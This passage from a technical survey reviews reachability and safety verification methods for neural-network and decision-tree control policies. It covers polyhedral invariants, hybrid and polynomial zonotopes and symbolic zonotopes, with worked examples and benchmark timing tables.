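| ε = 0 | [9, 11] | [9, 10], [10, 11] | not needed |
| ε = 0.5 | [9, 11] | [8.5, 10], [10, 11.5] | [8.5, 9], [9.5, 11], [9, 10.5], [11, 11.5] |

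Without error, the sets after one step lie inside the starting set. With error, the first step produces gaps below and above the starting range, but every interval after the second step lies inside an earlier one. The gap therefore never falls below 8.5 metres. Because each step has its own d, the proof covers every sequence of errors.

### Choosing the directions

The user chooses the directions by hand for each task. Boxes produced the false crash in the car-following task described earlier. Octagons avoid that false crash because they bound the gap between the cars, but they still gave no proof. They also bound the cars' absolute positions, and since both cars keep driving, every step produces positions that no earlier set contains, so the analysis never stops.

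The template that worked bounds the follower's acceleration, the leader's speed, the difference in speed and the gap, each from above and below. It does not bound the absolute positions, so the polyhedra are unbounded along the road. This lets a later set fit inside an earlier one.

Later work automates part of the choice of directions. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reuses the same step for policies that choose actions at random, and bounds what can happen over a fixed number of time steps. For such policies, Bacci derives directions from the boundary between the network's decisions, which reduces the number of polyhedra. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) adapts the polytopes automatically for linear systems with ReLU policies.

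### Times and failures on three tasks

Bacci and colleagues trained policies with two hidden layers on three control problems and gave the verifier 300 seconds for each policy on a four-core computer. In the bouncing-ball task, the policy hits a ball downward with a piston to keep it bouncing. Cart-pole is the balancing task from the previous section, here with the pole's angle limited to 12 degrees. The averages in the table include only successful proofs.

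| Task | Directions | Proved safe | Steps until containment | Polyhedra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | box | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagon | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Car following, ε = 0 | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Car following, ε = 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
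| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

An error of 5 centimetres in the gap and 0.05 m/s in the speed reduced the number of safety proofs from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the policies remain safe under perturbation, but the experiment does not establish this because the method cannot prove a policy unsafe. The other 17 policies may be unsafe, the enclosures may have been too coarse, or the verification may have run out of time. The average time was shorter with error, but this does not show that the problem was easier, since the average covers only the five policies that passed.

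Boxes and octagons failed for every policy on the car-following and cart-pole tasks. So did a simpler method that first computes the range of observations for each action from the network alone, then applies these ranges to the dynamics. Solving for the network and the dynamics together seems essential here.

The printed numbers for the car-following task cannot all be right. The gap starts at 30 metres or more, the follower drives 8 m/s faster than the leader, and it brakes at 1 m/s². Matching the leader's speed takes 8 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by about 32 metres. From the smallest starting gap, the follower would crash even if it braked constantly, so no policy could be safe. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, since the printed formula for the follower's speed also clearly uses position where it should use the previous speed. Readers therefore cannot tell exactly which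 starting states the 20 proofs cover.

The cart-pole template is an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity, so it places no limit on the cart's position or speed, both of which the policy observes. A neuron that depends on an unbounded input has no largest value, and the encoding as published drops every state that pushes the neuron beyond M, so strictly the cart-pole proofs do not cover those states. Bacci and colleagues write that M does not restrict the system's states, which is correct when the template bounds everything the policy observes, as in car following.

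The method covers uncertain initial states, bounded disturbances and bounded observation errors, but the experiments include nonzero observation error only for the car-following task. The certificates also assume discrete time steps and a finite set of actions.

### Training a controller to stay inside a chosen polytope

Bacci and colleagues start with a trained policy and search for an invariant set. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, instead choose a polytope first and train the controller until no trajectory can leave it. Their systems run in continuous time, so a polytope is invariant if the state never moves outward at any of its faces.

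Their simplest example has a position p, a velocity v and a force u, with p changing at rate v and v at rate u. No box around the origin can be invariant. At the corner where p and v are both 1, the position is increasing, and the force cannot stop it instantly. Adding the inequality −1 ≤ p + v ≤ 1 cuts off this corner. With the force u = −2p − 3v, one can then check the faces by hand:

- At p = 1, the new inequality requires v ≤ 0, so the position does not increase.
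- At v = 1, p lies in [−1, 0], so v changes at a rate of −2p − 3, which is at most −1.
- At p + v = 1, the sum changes at a rate of v + u = −2(p + v) = −2.

The opposite faces follow by symmetry. For a neural network, the method treats p, v and p + v as three separate coordinates, in which the polytope becomes part of a box. It bounds the network with linear functions on each face, much as CARRL does, and combines these with bounds on the dynamics from immrax, a toolbox for interval analysis. This gives one number per face, and the polytope is invariant if every number has the right sign. For the last face in the example, the computed bound is −4/3 instead of the true −2, which is conservative but sufficient.

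This check is fast enough to run at every training step. Harapanahalli and Coogan add a penalty for each wrong sign to the training objective, so ordinary gradient descent pushes the controller towards invariance, which is proved only once all the signs are right.

Harapanahalli and Coogan tested their method on a model of a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, with errors of up to 2 per cent in each of its parameters. Training and certification took 150 seconds, including 139 seconds to compile the program. FI-ODE, an earlier method that samples the boundary of its set, took 2,758 seconds, but their method certified a set with only about 1 per cent of the volume of FI-ODE's. They suspect that this is because FI-ODE can adjust the shape of its set during training, while their polytope stays fixed.

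The method also scales to larger systems. Compilation and training took 43 seconds for a platoon of 4 vehicles (8 state variables) and about 25 minutes for 28 vehicles (56 state variables). The platoon proof allows disturbances of up to 10 per cent in each vehicle's acceleration. Neither experiment includes observation error or uses reinforcement learning. The Segway network imitates a standard linear controller, and the platoon network is trained only on the invariance penalty.

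### Storing many polytopes in one set

Hybrid zonotopes return to exact images but store them more compactly. They extend a zonotope with binary factors, each of which is either −1 or 1, and with linear equations that the factors must satisfy:

{ c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₘgₘ + b₁h₁ + … + bₖhₖ : ξᵢ in [−1, 1], bⱼ in {−1, 1}, Aξ + Bb = e }.

For instance, 1.5b + 0.5ξ describes the separate intervals [−2, −1] and [1, 2]. With k binary factors, one hybrid zonotope can represent up to 2ᵏ polytopes.

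*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) encodes a network with n neurons using 4n ordinary generators, n binary generators and 3n equations. For 20 neurons, this is 80 ordinary generators, 20 binary generators and 60 equations, in place of up to 1,048,576 polytopes. Checking whether the set meets an unsafe region can still take exponential time, because it again requires solving a mixed-integer program.

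*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the approach to recurrent controllers, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next. The method stores pairs of initial and current states, so the set records which initial state led to which current state. Only neurons whose input range contains zero in its interior need a binary factor.

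Users can also cap the number of binary factors. The method ranks the undecided neurons by −αβ/2, the area of the smallest triangle around the neuron's graph. It represents the neurons with the largest areas exactly and replaces the others with their triangles. Raising the cap never makes the enclosure larger, and the enclosure is exact once the cap reaches the number of undecided neurons.

Exact sets can also refute safety. Zhang and Xu start from an unsafe region, compute every initial state that leads there in five steps, and obtain concrete unsafe trajectories. Their test system has two carts with springs and dampers, and nine neurons are undecided by the fifth step. The example is small, and its five steps cover half a second. The analysis replaces the carts' dynamics with a trained network, so the result applies to that network and not directly to the carts. It does not include observation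 error.

### Splitting sets along a decision tree

A decision tree is easier to analyse than a neural network. Each leaf has a single action, and the states that lead to it form a box because the tree compares one state variable at a time with a threshold. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) splits the current set along these boxes and applies each leaf's action to its piece, so it needs no integer variables for the policy.

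The best set type depends on the task, because boxes stay exact under these cuts while zonotopes stay exact under linear dynamics. VESPA uses boxes for cart-pole and zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, in which a car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley.

When a proof fails, VESPA traces the offending set back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes from those states. It labels a policy "unsafe" if the proof fails, but the policy's safety is unknown unless a simulation confirms the failure.

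On MountainCarContinuous, none of the original policies had a proof for all starting positions. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps. Retraining from ordinary starting states produced this proof in 46 runs, so much of the gain came from repeated training and verification alone.

On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 for ordinary retraining. No run reached the target of 200 steps, and 40 of 48 ran out of memory. The average score also fell from 496 to 423. But a high score is weak evidence of safety. König and colleagues found one near-perfect tree that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states.

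VESPA assumes exact observations. An error bound ε would be simple to add by growing each leaf's box by ε on every side, because a leaf's action is possible whenever the true state lies within ε of its box. However, neighbouring boxes would then overlap and create more pieces, and memory is already the limit on cart-pole.

VESPA's cart-pole result and the unlimited-time proofs of Bacci and colleagues concern different properties, so VESPA's result is not necessarily weaker. VESPA tracks all four state variables and requires the cart to stay within its allowed area, while Bacci and colleagues let the cart move freely and check only the pole's angle. A policy that keeps the pole upright while the cart drifts away forever would meet their condition but not VESPA's.

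## Polynomial zonotopes through a policy network

Exact methods need a binary choice for every ReLU whose input can change sign, while ordinary zonotopes replace the ReLU with a straight band. In 2022, Kochdumper and colleagues proposed an intermediate method that replaces each activation function with a parabola and needs no binary choices. It encloses every action the policy can return for one box of observations, so it bounds the action for a single decision.

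### Five steps for each neuron

If the policy observes two quantities, o₁ and o₂, with error bound ε, the input set is

(o₁ + εα₁, o₂ + εα₂), with α₁ and α₂ in [−1, 1].

The method works through the network layer by layer and takes five steps for each neuron:

1. Multiply the current set by the neuron's weights and add its constant. This gives the set of possible inputs to the neuron.
2. Compute an interval [l, u] that contains these inputs.
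3. Choose a quadratic g(x) = a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ that is close to the activation function on [l, u].
4. Apply g to the set of inputs.
5. Bound the difference between the activation function and g on [l, u], and add this interval to the result as a new independent factor.

The fifth step makes the method sound whichever quadratic the third step chooses. A poor fit only increases the error and makes the enclosure more conservative.

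All neurons in a layer share the dependent factors α, so the set captures how their outputs vary together. After the last layer, the set contains every possible action. If the policy picks the action with the highest output, one can subtract one action's output from another's within the set. If the difference is positive everywhere in the set, the policy never picks the action with the lower output.

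### A parabola for the ReLU

If a ReLU's input can change sign, Kochdumper and colleagues require the parabola to be zero with zero slope at l and to equal u at u. Their coefficients simplify to

g(x) = u · ((x − l)/(u − l))².

For inputs in [−1, 1], this is g(x) = 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25. The difference ReLU(x) − g(x) is −(x + 1)²/4 for negative x and −(x − 1)²/4 for positive x, so it lies in [−0.25, 0]. The straight band from the first section has an error interval of [−0.25, 0.25], which is twice as wide.

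The advantage depends on where zero lies in the interval. The formulas give these error widths:

| Input interval | Straight band | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| [−3, 1] | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| [−1, 3] | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| [−9, 1] | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| [−1, 9] | 0.90 | 1.87 |

For [−1, 9], the parabola is much worse than the line. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the formula loses accuracy when one limit is much larger than the other, and suggest computing several fits and keeping the one with the smallest error.

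On [−1, 1], the quadratic 0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.0625 is even closer to the ReLU, staying within ±0.0625 of it and halving the error width again. Yet in the researchers' experiments, the earlier formula usually enclosed the network's image more tightly than a parabola fitted by regression. A small error at one neuron therefore does not guarantee a tight result for the network. Part of the reason may be how the method computes intervals, described below.

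### Fits for sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are smooth, S-shaped functions with ranges (0, 1) and (−1, 1), respectively. Kochdumper and colleagues describe two ways to fit a quadratic to them. A Taylor expansion matches the function's value, slope and curvature at the midpoint of [l, u]. Polynomial regression minimises the average squared difference between the quadratic and the function at ten evenly spaced points in the interval.

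For tanh on [−1, 1], symmetry makes the quadratic term vanish, so Taylor expansion and regression both produce a straight line. The Taylor line is x, with an error of up to 0.238 at the ends. Regression gives about 0.82x, with an error of at most 0.057. The standard zonotope enclosure uses a slope of 0.42 and has an error of up to 0.342. On [0, 2], tanh bends in only one direction, so the quadratic term helps a great deal. The error interval is 0.13 wide for the Taylor parabola, compared with 0.82 for the zonotope enclosure.

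Regression usually gave better results than Taylor expansions in the researchers' tests. Xie and Alanwar (2026) analyse a more basic weakness of Taylor expansions in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. On wide input intervals, raising the degree makes Taylor expansions worse, while Chebyshev polynomials keep improving.

The method bounds the error of a fit by sampling the difference between the function and the quadratic. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 0.25, that of tanh never exceeds 1, and the slope of the quadratic is easy to bound. Together, these limits bound how much the difference can change between two samples. The method places the samples close enough together that the resulting error bounds are at most 0.001 too wide.

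### Why the shape matters with two actions

Suppose a policy observes one quantity x in [−1, 1] and returns a steering command u₁ = x and a speed u₂ = ReLU(x). The possible actions form a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). An obstacle lies straight ahead, so an action is unsafe if the steering is between −0.2 and 0.2 and the speed is at least 0.4. The policy never takes an unsafe action, because its speed is at most 0.2 when its steering is in that range.

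No convex enclosure can prove it. Any convex set that contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) also contains their midpoint, (0, 0.5), which is unsafe. The polynomial zonotope is

(α, 0.25 + 0.5α + 0.25α² + e), with α in [−1, 1] and e in [−0.25, 0].

When the steering is at most 0.2, the speed in this set is at most 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.36, so the policy is safe.

The proof works because both actions depend on the same factor α. If the condition limited only the speed, a plain box would give the exact range [0, 1], so the curved shape would not help. The curved shape helps when the condition involves several actions at once or the dynamics combine them.

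### How fast the sets grow

Squaring a set multiplies every generator by every other. If the input to a layer has h generators with dependent factors and q with independent factors, one quadratic step can produce

h + h(h + 1)/2 dependent and q + hq + q(q + 1)/2 independent generators.

Kochdumper and colleagues could keep the products exact by turning all independent factors into dependent ones, but they accept a slightly larger set to save time. A product such as α₁β₁ lies in [−1, 1], so a new independent factor can replace it. A square such as β₁² lies in [0, 1] and becomes 0.5 + 0.5β₂. Each replacement loses the connection to the original factors.

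Even so, the numbers quickly become unmanageable. The next table assumes five inputs, layers of 50 neurons whose input ranges all contain zero, and no order reduction. Generators that multiply the same product of dependent factors are merged.

| Stage | Dependent generators | Independent generators |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 20 | 50 |
| After layer 2 | 125 | 2,375 |
| After layer 3 | 1,286 | about 3.1 million |

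One remedy is to use straight bands in the deeper layers, since linear functions create no products. Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) left open how to decide automatically which layers should get quadratics. For very large networks, even the first quadratic layer may require too much computation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses language models with CORA, the toolbox that also contains the polynomial zonotope method, but uses ordinary zonotopes because their basic operations require little computation.

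### Bounds that are themselves enclosures

The second step needs an interval for every neuron. Finding the exact interval means minimising and maximising a polynomial in many variables, which would take far too long for each neuron. The method instead bounds each generator separately. If a generator's exponents are all even, its product lies in [0, 1]; otherwise, it lies in [−1, 1].

For the ReLU on [−1, 1], the parabola contributes 0.25 + 0.5α + 0.25α². Its true range is [0, 1], but the quick rule returns [−0.25, 1] because it takes α = −1 in one term and α² = 0 in the other. Adding the error gives [−0.5, 1], the same interval as the straight band. The polynomial zonotope is still the tighter set, but its quick bounds are no tighter, and the next layer uses those bounds to choose its fits.

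The same rule gives [−0.5, 1.125] for the closer parabola 0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.0625. Its larger quadratic term widens the interval more than its smaller error narrows it, which may help explain why the closest fit is not always the best.

Splitting the range of α tightens the bounds. Applying the rule separately to α in [−1, 0] and α in [0, 1] improves the bound for the parabola from [−0.25, 1] to [−0.0625, 1]. The method splits only a set it has already computed, so it does not have to analyse the network again. But each further round of splitting can double the number of pieces.

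### Order reduction

Order reduction, introduced in the first section, limits the number of generators. For polynomial zonotopes, Kochdumper replaces only the shortest generators, so the longer ones keep their dependent factors.

The replacement also uses the fact that even powers are never negative. In an example from the thesis, the generator (0.4, 0) multiplies a product of squares, so it adds between 0 and 0.4 to the first coordinate. The method therefore moves the centre by 0.2 and adds only 0.2 to the new generator.

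### Merging similar powers

Order reduction can be very conservative when large generators nearly cancel. Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications*, give this example:

(2, 2) + α₁α₂⁴ (1, 2) + α₁α₂² (−1, 3).

In the first coordinate, the two terms add up to α₁(α₂⁴ − α₂²), which is at most 0.25 in absolute value, so the coordinate lies in [1.75, 2.25]. A zonotope enclosure gives each generator its own factor, so the terms no longer cancel and the range grows to [0, 4].

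Exponent relaxation makes the powers equal before this happens. On [−1, 1], α₂⁴ and α₂² differ by at most 0.25. The method replaces the fourth power with the square and covers the difference with an independent factor β:

(2, 2) + α₁α₂² (0, 5) + β (0.25, 0.5).

The cancellation now happens inside the generator (0, 5). A zonotope enclosure of this set gives the correct range [1.75, 2.25] for the first coordinate. The second coordinate's range widens slightly, from [−3, 7] to [−3.5, 7.5], but the zonotope's area falls from 20 to 5.

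Squaring produces many generators whose products differ only in the power of one factor. Ladner and Althoff treat the generators as nodes of a graph and draw an edge wherever one power could replace another. For each generator, a greedy rule keeps the edge with the smallest error. Powers below a threshold are not replaced, and the user can adjust this threshold to trade accuracy for simplicity. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the set.

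Ladner and Althoff tested the method on a handwritten-digit classifier, not a policy, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. They chose one image and increased the allowed perturbation until ordinary zonotopes failed to prove the classification.

| Method | Splits the output set | Time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | no | 0.05 s | unknown |
| Polynomial zonotope | no | 0.16 s | unknown |
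| Polynomial zonotope | yes | 23.22 s | proved |
| With exponent relaxation | no | 0.27 s | proved |

Relaxation was 86 times as fast as splitting, but this speedup was measured on a single image, and the polynomial method analysed a much smaller network than the original. Ladner and Althoff built the smaller network with formal error bounds, so a proof for it also covers the original.

A second experiment used random networks and averaged 50 runs for each size. It compared the areas of enclosures projected onto two directions, because volumes are hard to compute in ten dimensions. For the largest ReLU networks, with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, the zonotope enclosure with relaxation had 19 per cent of the area of the one without it, but 2.8 times the area of the one obtained by splitting. For sigmoid networks of the same size, the enclosure with relaxation had 29 per cent of the area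 of the one obtained by splitting.

Ladner and Althoff write that relaxation often comes close to splitting, which fits many of the sigmoid results but fits the ReLU results less well. For the interval bounds of the largest ReLU networks, the relaxed box had 802 times the volume of the box from splitting. Spread over ten outputs, that makes each interval roughly twice as wide.

### Comparison with other sets

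In 2022, Kochdumper and colleagues compared their enclosures with those of three other methods on random networks with two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and two outputs. Ordinary zonotopes work for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. Star sets, which add linear constraints to the factors of a zonotope-like set, were available only for ReLU. Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval for the error, were available only for sigmoid and tanh.

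The polynomial zonotopes gave the tightest enclosures in all three plots. Zonotopes and star sets gave convex enclosures, although the exact images were not convex. Taylor models captured some of the curvature but were less precise. The researchers say this is because the regression fits are usually closer than the Taylor expansions and the error interval of a Taylor model grows quickly. Kochdumper shows that Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can describe the same sets. The difference in precision comes from the calculations, since zonotopes, unlike intervals, can represent how errors in different coordinates are related.

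These plots show that the method can work as intended, but they give no areas and cover only one small random network for each activation function.

### Times on ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a set of networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. ACAS Xu was a benchmark in the annual competition for neural network verifiers in 2021 and 2022, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) still includes it.

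Kochdumper and colleagues ran their method on the competition's machine and compared their times with the published times of 13 tools. The table shows the times in seconds for five of these tools. A dash means the tool failed to prove the property.

| Network, property | Polynomial zonotopes | nnenum | VeriNet | CROWN | Marabou | nnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, property 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.37 | 0.66 | – |
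| 2.3, property 4 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.57 | – |
| 3.5, property 3 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.61 | – |
| 4.5, property 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 5.6, property 3 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.66 | – |

Polynomial zonotopes were the fastest of the 14 methods on the first problem, but nnenum was two to six times as fast as polynomial zonotopes on the other four. The researchers call the five problems a small but representative excerpt and conclude that their method is about as fast as the best tool on some problems.

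The method used quadratics, fitted by regression, only in the first two layers and straight bands in the other four. It also split the input set repeatedly until it reached an answer, which is effective here because the networks have only five inputs. Without a run that uses straight bands in all six layers, we cannot tell how much the quadratics affected the times.

### Uncertain weights

Polynomial zonotopes can also describe uncertainty in the network itself. In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) study networks built as physical circuits, whose weights vary with the manufacturing process. They model each weight as a cubic polynomial in two process parameters, plus a small error term. The possible weights thus form a polynomial zonotope, which the method multiplies by the set of inputs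 to each layer. Because all weights depend on the same two parameters, the polynomial zonotope keeps track of how they vary together.

For a digit classifier, the analysis took 1.77 seconds per image after a one-time setup of 12 minutes, compared with more than eight hours of circuit simulation. On average, the enclosures contained 97.8 per cent of the simulated outputs. They missed some because the model covers only parameter values within three standard deviations, so the proof holds for that range and not for every circuit a factory might produce. Without variation, the classifier was correct on 87 of 100 test images, and Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues proved that it stays correct on 59 of them over the modelled range.

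## Polynomial zonotopes around the control loop

Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) describe control loops as the main application of their network enclosure. The set of actions goes into a model of the system, and the resulting states go back into the policy.

### One control period at a time

A digital controller updates its action at fixed times and holds it constant in between. The algorithm begins with the set of initial states and repeats four steps for every control period:

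1. Pass the current set of states R through the policy to get a set Y that contains every possible action.
2. Join R and Y into one set of pairs (x, u), each consisting of a state and an action.
3. Advance all pairs through the dynamics for one control period.
4. Drop the action coordinates. The remaining set contains every state at the next control time and becomes the new R.

The third step uses the equations

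dx/dt = f(x, u, w), du/dt = 0,

where w is a bounded disturbance. The action becomes an extra state variable that never changes, so the method can use an existing reachability algorithm for systems without neural networks. This step also encloses the states between control times, so the union of all these sets covers every moment up to a chosen final time. The proof ends there, whereas the polyhedral method of Bacci and colleagues can prove safety for unlimited time.

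The second step determines how tight the result is. The usual way to join two sets pairs every state in R with every action in Y. This is sound, but most of the pairs never occur, because the policy takes a particular action in each state. Step 1 builds Y from the factors of R, which lets Kochdumper and colleagues avoid the false pairs. If a product of factors multiplies one generator in R and another in Y, they stack the two into a single, longer generator. Generators that occur only in Y get zeros in the state coordinates.

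### States and actions with shared factors

The one-coordinate system from the first section shows the effect. The next state is x′ = x + u, the policy is u = −0.5(x + v), the state x lies in [−1, 1], and the observation error v lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. With x = α and v = 0.1β, the joined set is

(x, u) = α(1, −0.5) + β(0, −0.05).

These pairs form a thin, slanted strip with an area of 0.2. The box that pairs every state with every action has an area of 2.2. It includes pairs the policy never produces, such as the corner (1, 0.55), where the state is as high as possible and the action pushes it higher.

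Adding the two coordinates gives the next state, which ranges over [−0.55, 0.55] for the strip and [−1.55, 1.55] for the box, as in the first section.

The problem affects other set types too. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) notes that computing the state and action terms separately and then adding them gives a conservative result. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) make the same point about methods that apply the policy's extreme actions in every state, which a real policy would almost never do.

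### The motion between two decisions

Between control times, the state follows a differential equation that usually has no exact solution formula. The algorithm that encloses this motion divides time into short steps. In each step, it replaces the dynamics f with a Taylor polynomial around one point and adds a set that bounds the error. The algorithm builds on earlier work by Althoff, which Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) adapted to polynomial zonotopes in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*.

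This is circular, because the error depends on how far the states move during the step, and that movement depends on the error. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess, made by enlarging the error set from the previous step. It uses this guess to compute where the states can go, then bounds the actual error over that region. If the bound fits inside the guess, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, the algorithm enlarges the set and repeats the computation. One to three rounds were enough in the paper's benchmarks.

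Shared factors also help here. Kochdumper and Althoff use the example dx/dt = −x + x², with x in [−1, 1] and a step of one time unit. The linear part contributes 0.368α and the quadratic part 0.632α². A polynomial zonotope keeps the same α in both terms, so their sum has the range [−0.054, 1]. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent α² and replaces it with 0.5 + 0.5α₂, where α₂ is a new factor, which widens the range to [−0.368, 1].

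Neither range includes the error set yet. The error matters because the step is very long. A state that starts at −1 ends at about −0.225, outside the first range.

On larger systems, polynomial zonotopes can save time because their tighter sets make splitting unnecessary. For a drivetrain model with 11 state variables, Kochdumper and Althoff needed 15 seconds to prove a limit on the engine torque. With ordinary zonotopes, they had to split the sets, and the proof took 221 seconds. This model has no neural network, so the gain comes from the dynamics alone.

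### New factors for every sensor reading

In the 2022 algorithm, the policy observes the exact state, and the disturbance w affects only the dynamics. To account for observation error with a small change, one adds a box of radius ε to R before the first step, which gives every observed coordinate a new generator, and passes the enlarged set through the policy. The second step joins the resulting actions to the original R, because a sensor error changes the reading but not the state.

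Every reading has its own error, so every control period needs new factors. In the scalar example, the set grows as follows:

| Control period | Set of states | Range | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | α | ±1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5α − 0.05β₁ | ±0.55 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25α − 0.025β₁ − 0.05β₂ | ±0.325 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.125α − 0.0125β₁ − 0.025β₂ − 0.05β₃ | ±0.2125 | 4 |

The range shrinks while the list of factors gets longer. One might try to save space by using a single β for all readings, but this would assume that the sensor is always wrong by the same amount. Suppose the policy reacts more strongly, with u = −1.5(x + v). After two periods, the state is

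0.25x₀ + 0.75v₁ − 1.5v₂.

The state stays within ±0.325 if the two errors are equal, because they partly cancel, but it can reach 0.475 if they have opposite signs. A verifier that reused the factor would miss this state, so its proof would be unsound.

In the scalar example, order reduction can merge all the error generators without enlarging the set, because a single coordinate has only one direction. With several coordinates, merging usually enlarges the set. An aircraft model with 12 observed coordinates would gain 240 factors in 20 control periods from sensor error alone.

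Quadratic neuron fits multiply this growth. Suppose the set of states has 20 dependent generators and the policy observes four coordinates. Without observation error, one quadratic step produces up to 230 generators, by the formula in the previous section. Adding one error factor for each observed coordinate raises that maximum by 94, or 41 per cent.

The new generators are also independent, and they gradually make up more of the set. Kochdumper and Althoff describe the same growth in long calculations without sensor errors. When the independent part becomes too large, they enclose it with a few new dependent generators so later steps can track dependencies again. Each conversion enlarges the set slightly, and converting too often makes the result worse. Steady sensor noise would probably make these conversions more frequent.

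Everett and colleagues also allow a new bounded sensor error at every step and keep the link between state and action within the step, but they then store the next set as a box or as a polytope with chosen face directions. This keeps the representation from growing, but it discards how the states in the next set depend on earlier ones.

### The closed-loop results of 2022

Kochdumper and colleagues compared their method with published results for other tools, whose developers had tuned the settings themselves. In every task, the tool had to prove that the system reaches a goal or avoids an unsafe region. The first table gives times in seconds for ReLU policies, with a dash where the tool failed to prove the property. TORA is a cart on a spring that the policy steadies by rotating a weight.

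| Task | State variables | Sherlock | JuliaReach | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 30 | 2,040 | 13 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 526 | 93 | 3 |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 29 | 7 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second table covers five small systems with two or three state variables. Each cell gives the time for a sigmoid policy, then for a tanh policy.

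| Task | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 49 / 48 | 23 / 25 | 2 / 8 |
| B2 | 8 / – | 10 / 3 | 1 / – |
| B3 | 47 / 43 | 37 / 38 | 3 / 3 |
| B4 | 12 / 11 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 |
| B5 | 1,063 / 168 | 25 / 31 | 2 / 2 |

Polynomial zonotopes had their largest speed advantage over both POLAR and Verisig 2.0 on cruise control with a tanh policy. Polynomial zonotopes took 2 seconds, compared with 312 for POLAR and 1,512 for Verisig 2.0.

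The method failed on B2 with a tanh policy. Of the five tools tried on this problem, only POLAR succeeded, in 3 seconds. POLAR's proof shows that the system satisfies the property, so the method failed to verify something true, most likely because its enclosures were too large. Kochdumper and colleagues do not explain the failure.

They explain why the other tools were slower. Sherlock approximates the whole network with one polynomial, which is often imprecise. JuliaReach loses dependencies when it switches between two set types. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR use Taylor models, whose error intervals grow quickly.

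Kochdumper and colleagues write that their method is significantly faster than all others on all but two benchmarks. The tables show three exceptions: the failure on B2, a tie on the pendulum, and cruise control with a ReLU policy, where JuliaReach was faster. The times come from different computers, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 2 seconds versus 312 seconds is too large for hardware alone to explain.

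All of these policies observe the exact state, so the results do not show how much observation error would slow the method. The 2026 tool comparison later in the report gives more recent closed-loop results.

### Labelled factors: symbolic zonotopes and polynotopes

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) preserves dependencies by giving every factor a permanent label. The labelled factors are called symbols and are treated like variables in algebra, so s₁ − s₁ is 0, whereas subtracting the interval [−1, 1] from itself gives [−2, 2].

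Their introductory example is the system x′ = sin(x) − u + 0.1w, with x in [0, 1] and w in [−1, 1]. Each part becomes a linear expression, with extra symbols for approximation errors:

x = 0.5 + 0.5s₁

sin(x) = 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄

u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂

w = s₅

The state symbol s₁ appears in both sin(x) and u, so the two terms partly cancel. The next state has centre 0.35 and radius 0.22 + 0.1 + 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.45, so it lies in [−0.10, 0.80]. Without the labels, the radius would be 0.85 and the range [−0.50, 1.20].

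The labels also help when the model takes several short time steps while the action stays the same. Suppose x₁ = −x₀ + u and x₂ = −x₁ + u, with x₀ and u in [−1, 1]. Substitution gives x₂ = x₀, which lies in [−1, 1]. Computing an interval for each step separately gives [−3, 3] for x₂, because this loses the fact that both steps use the same u.

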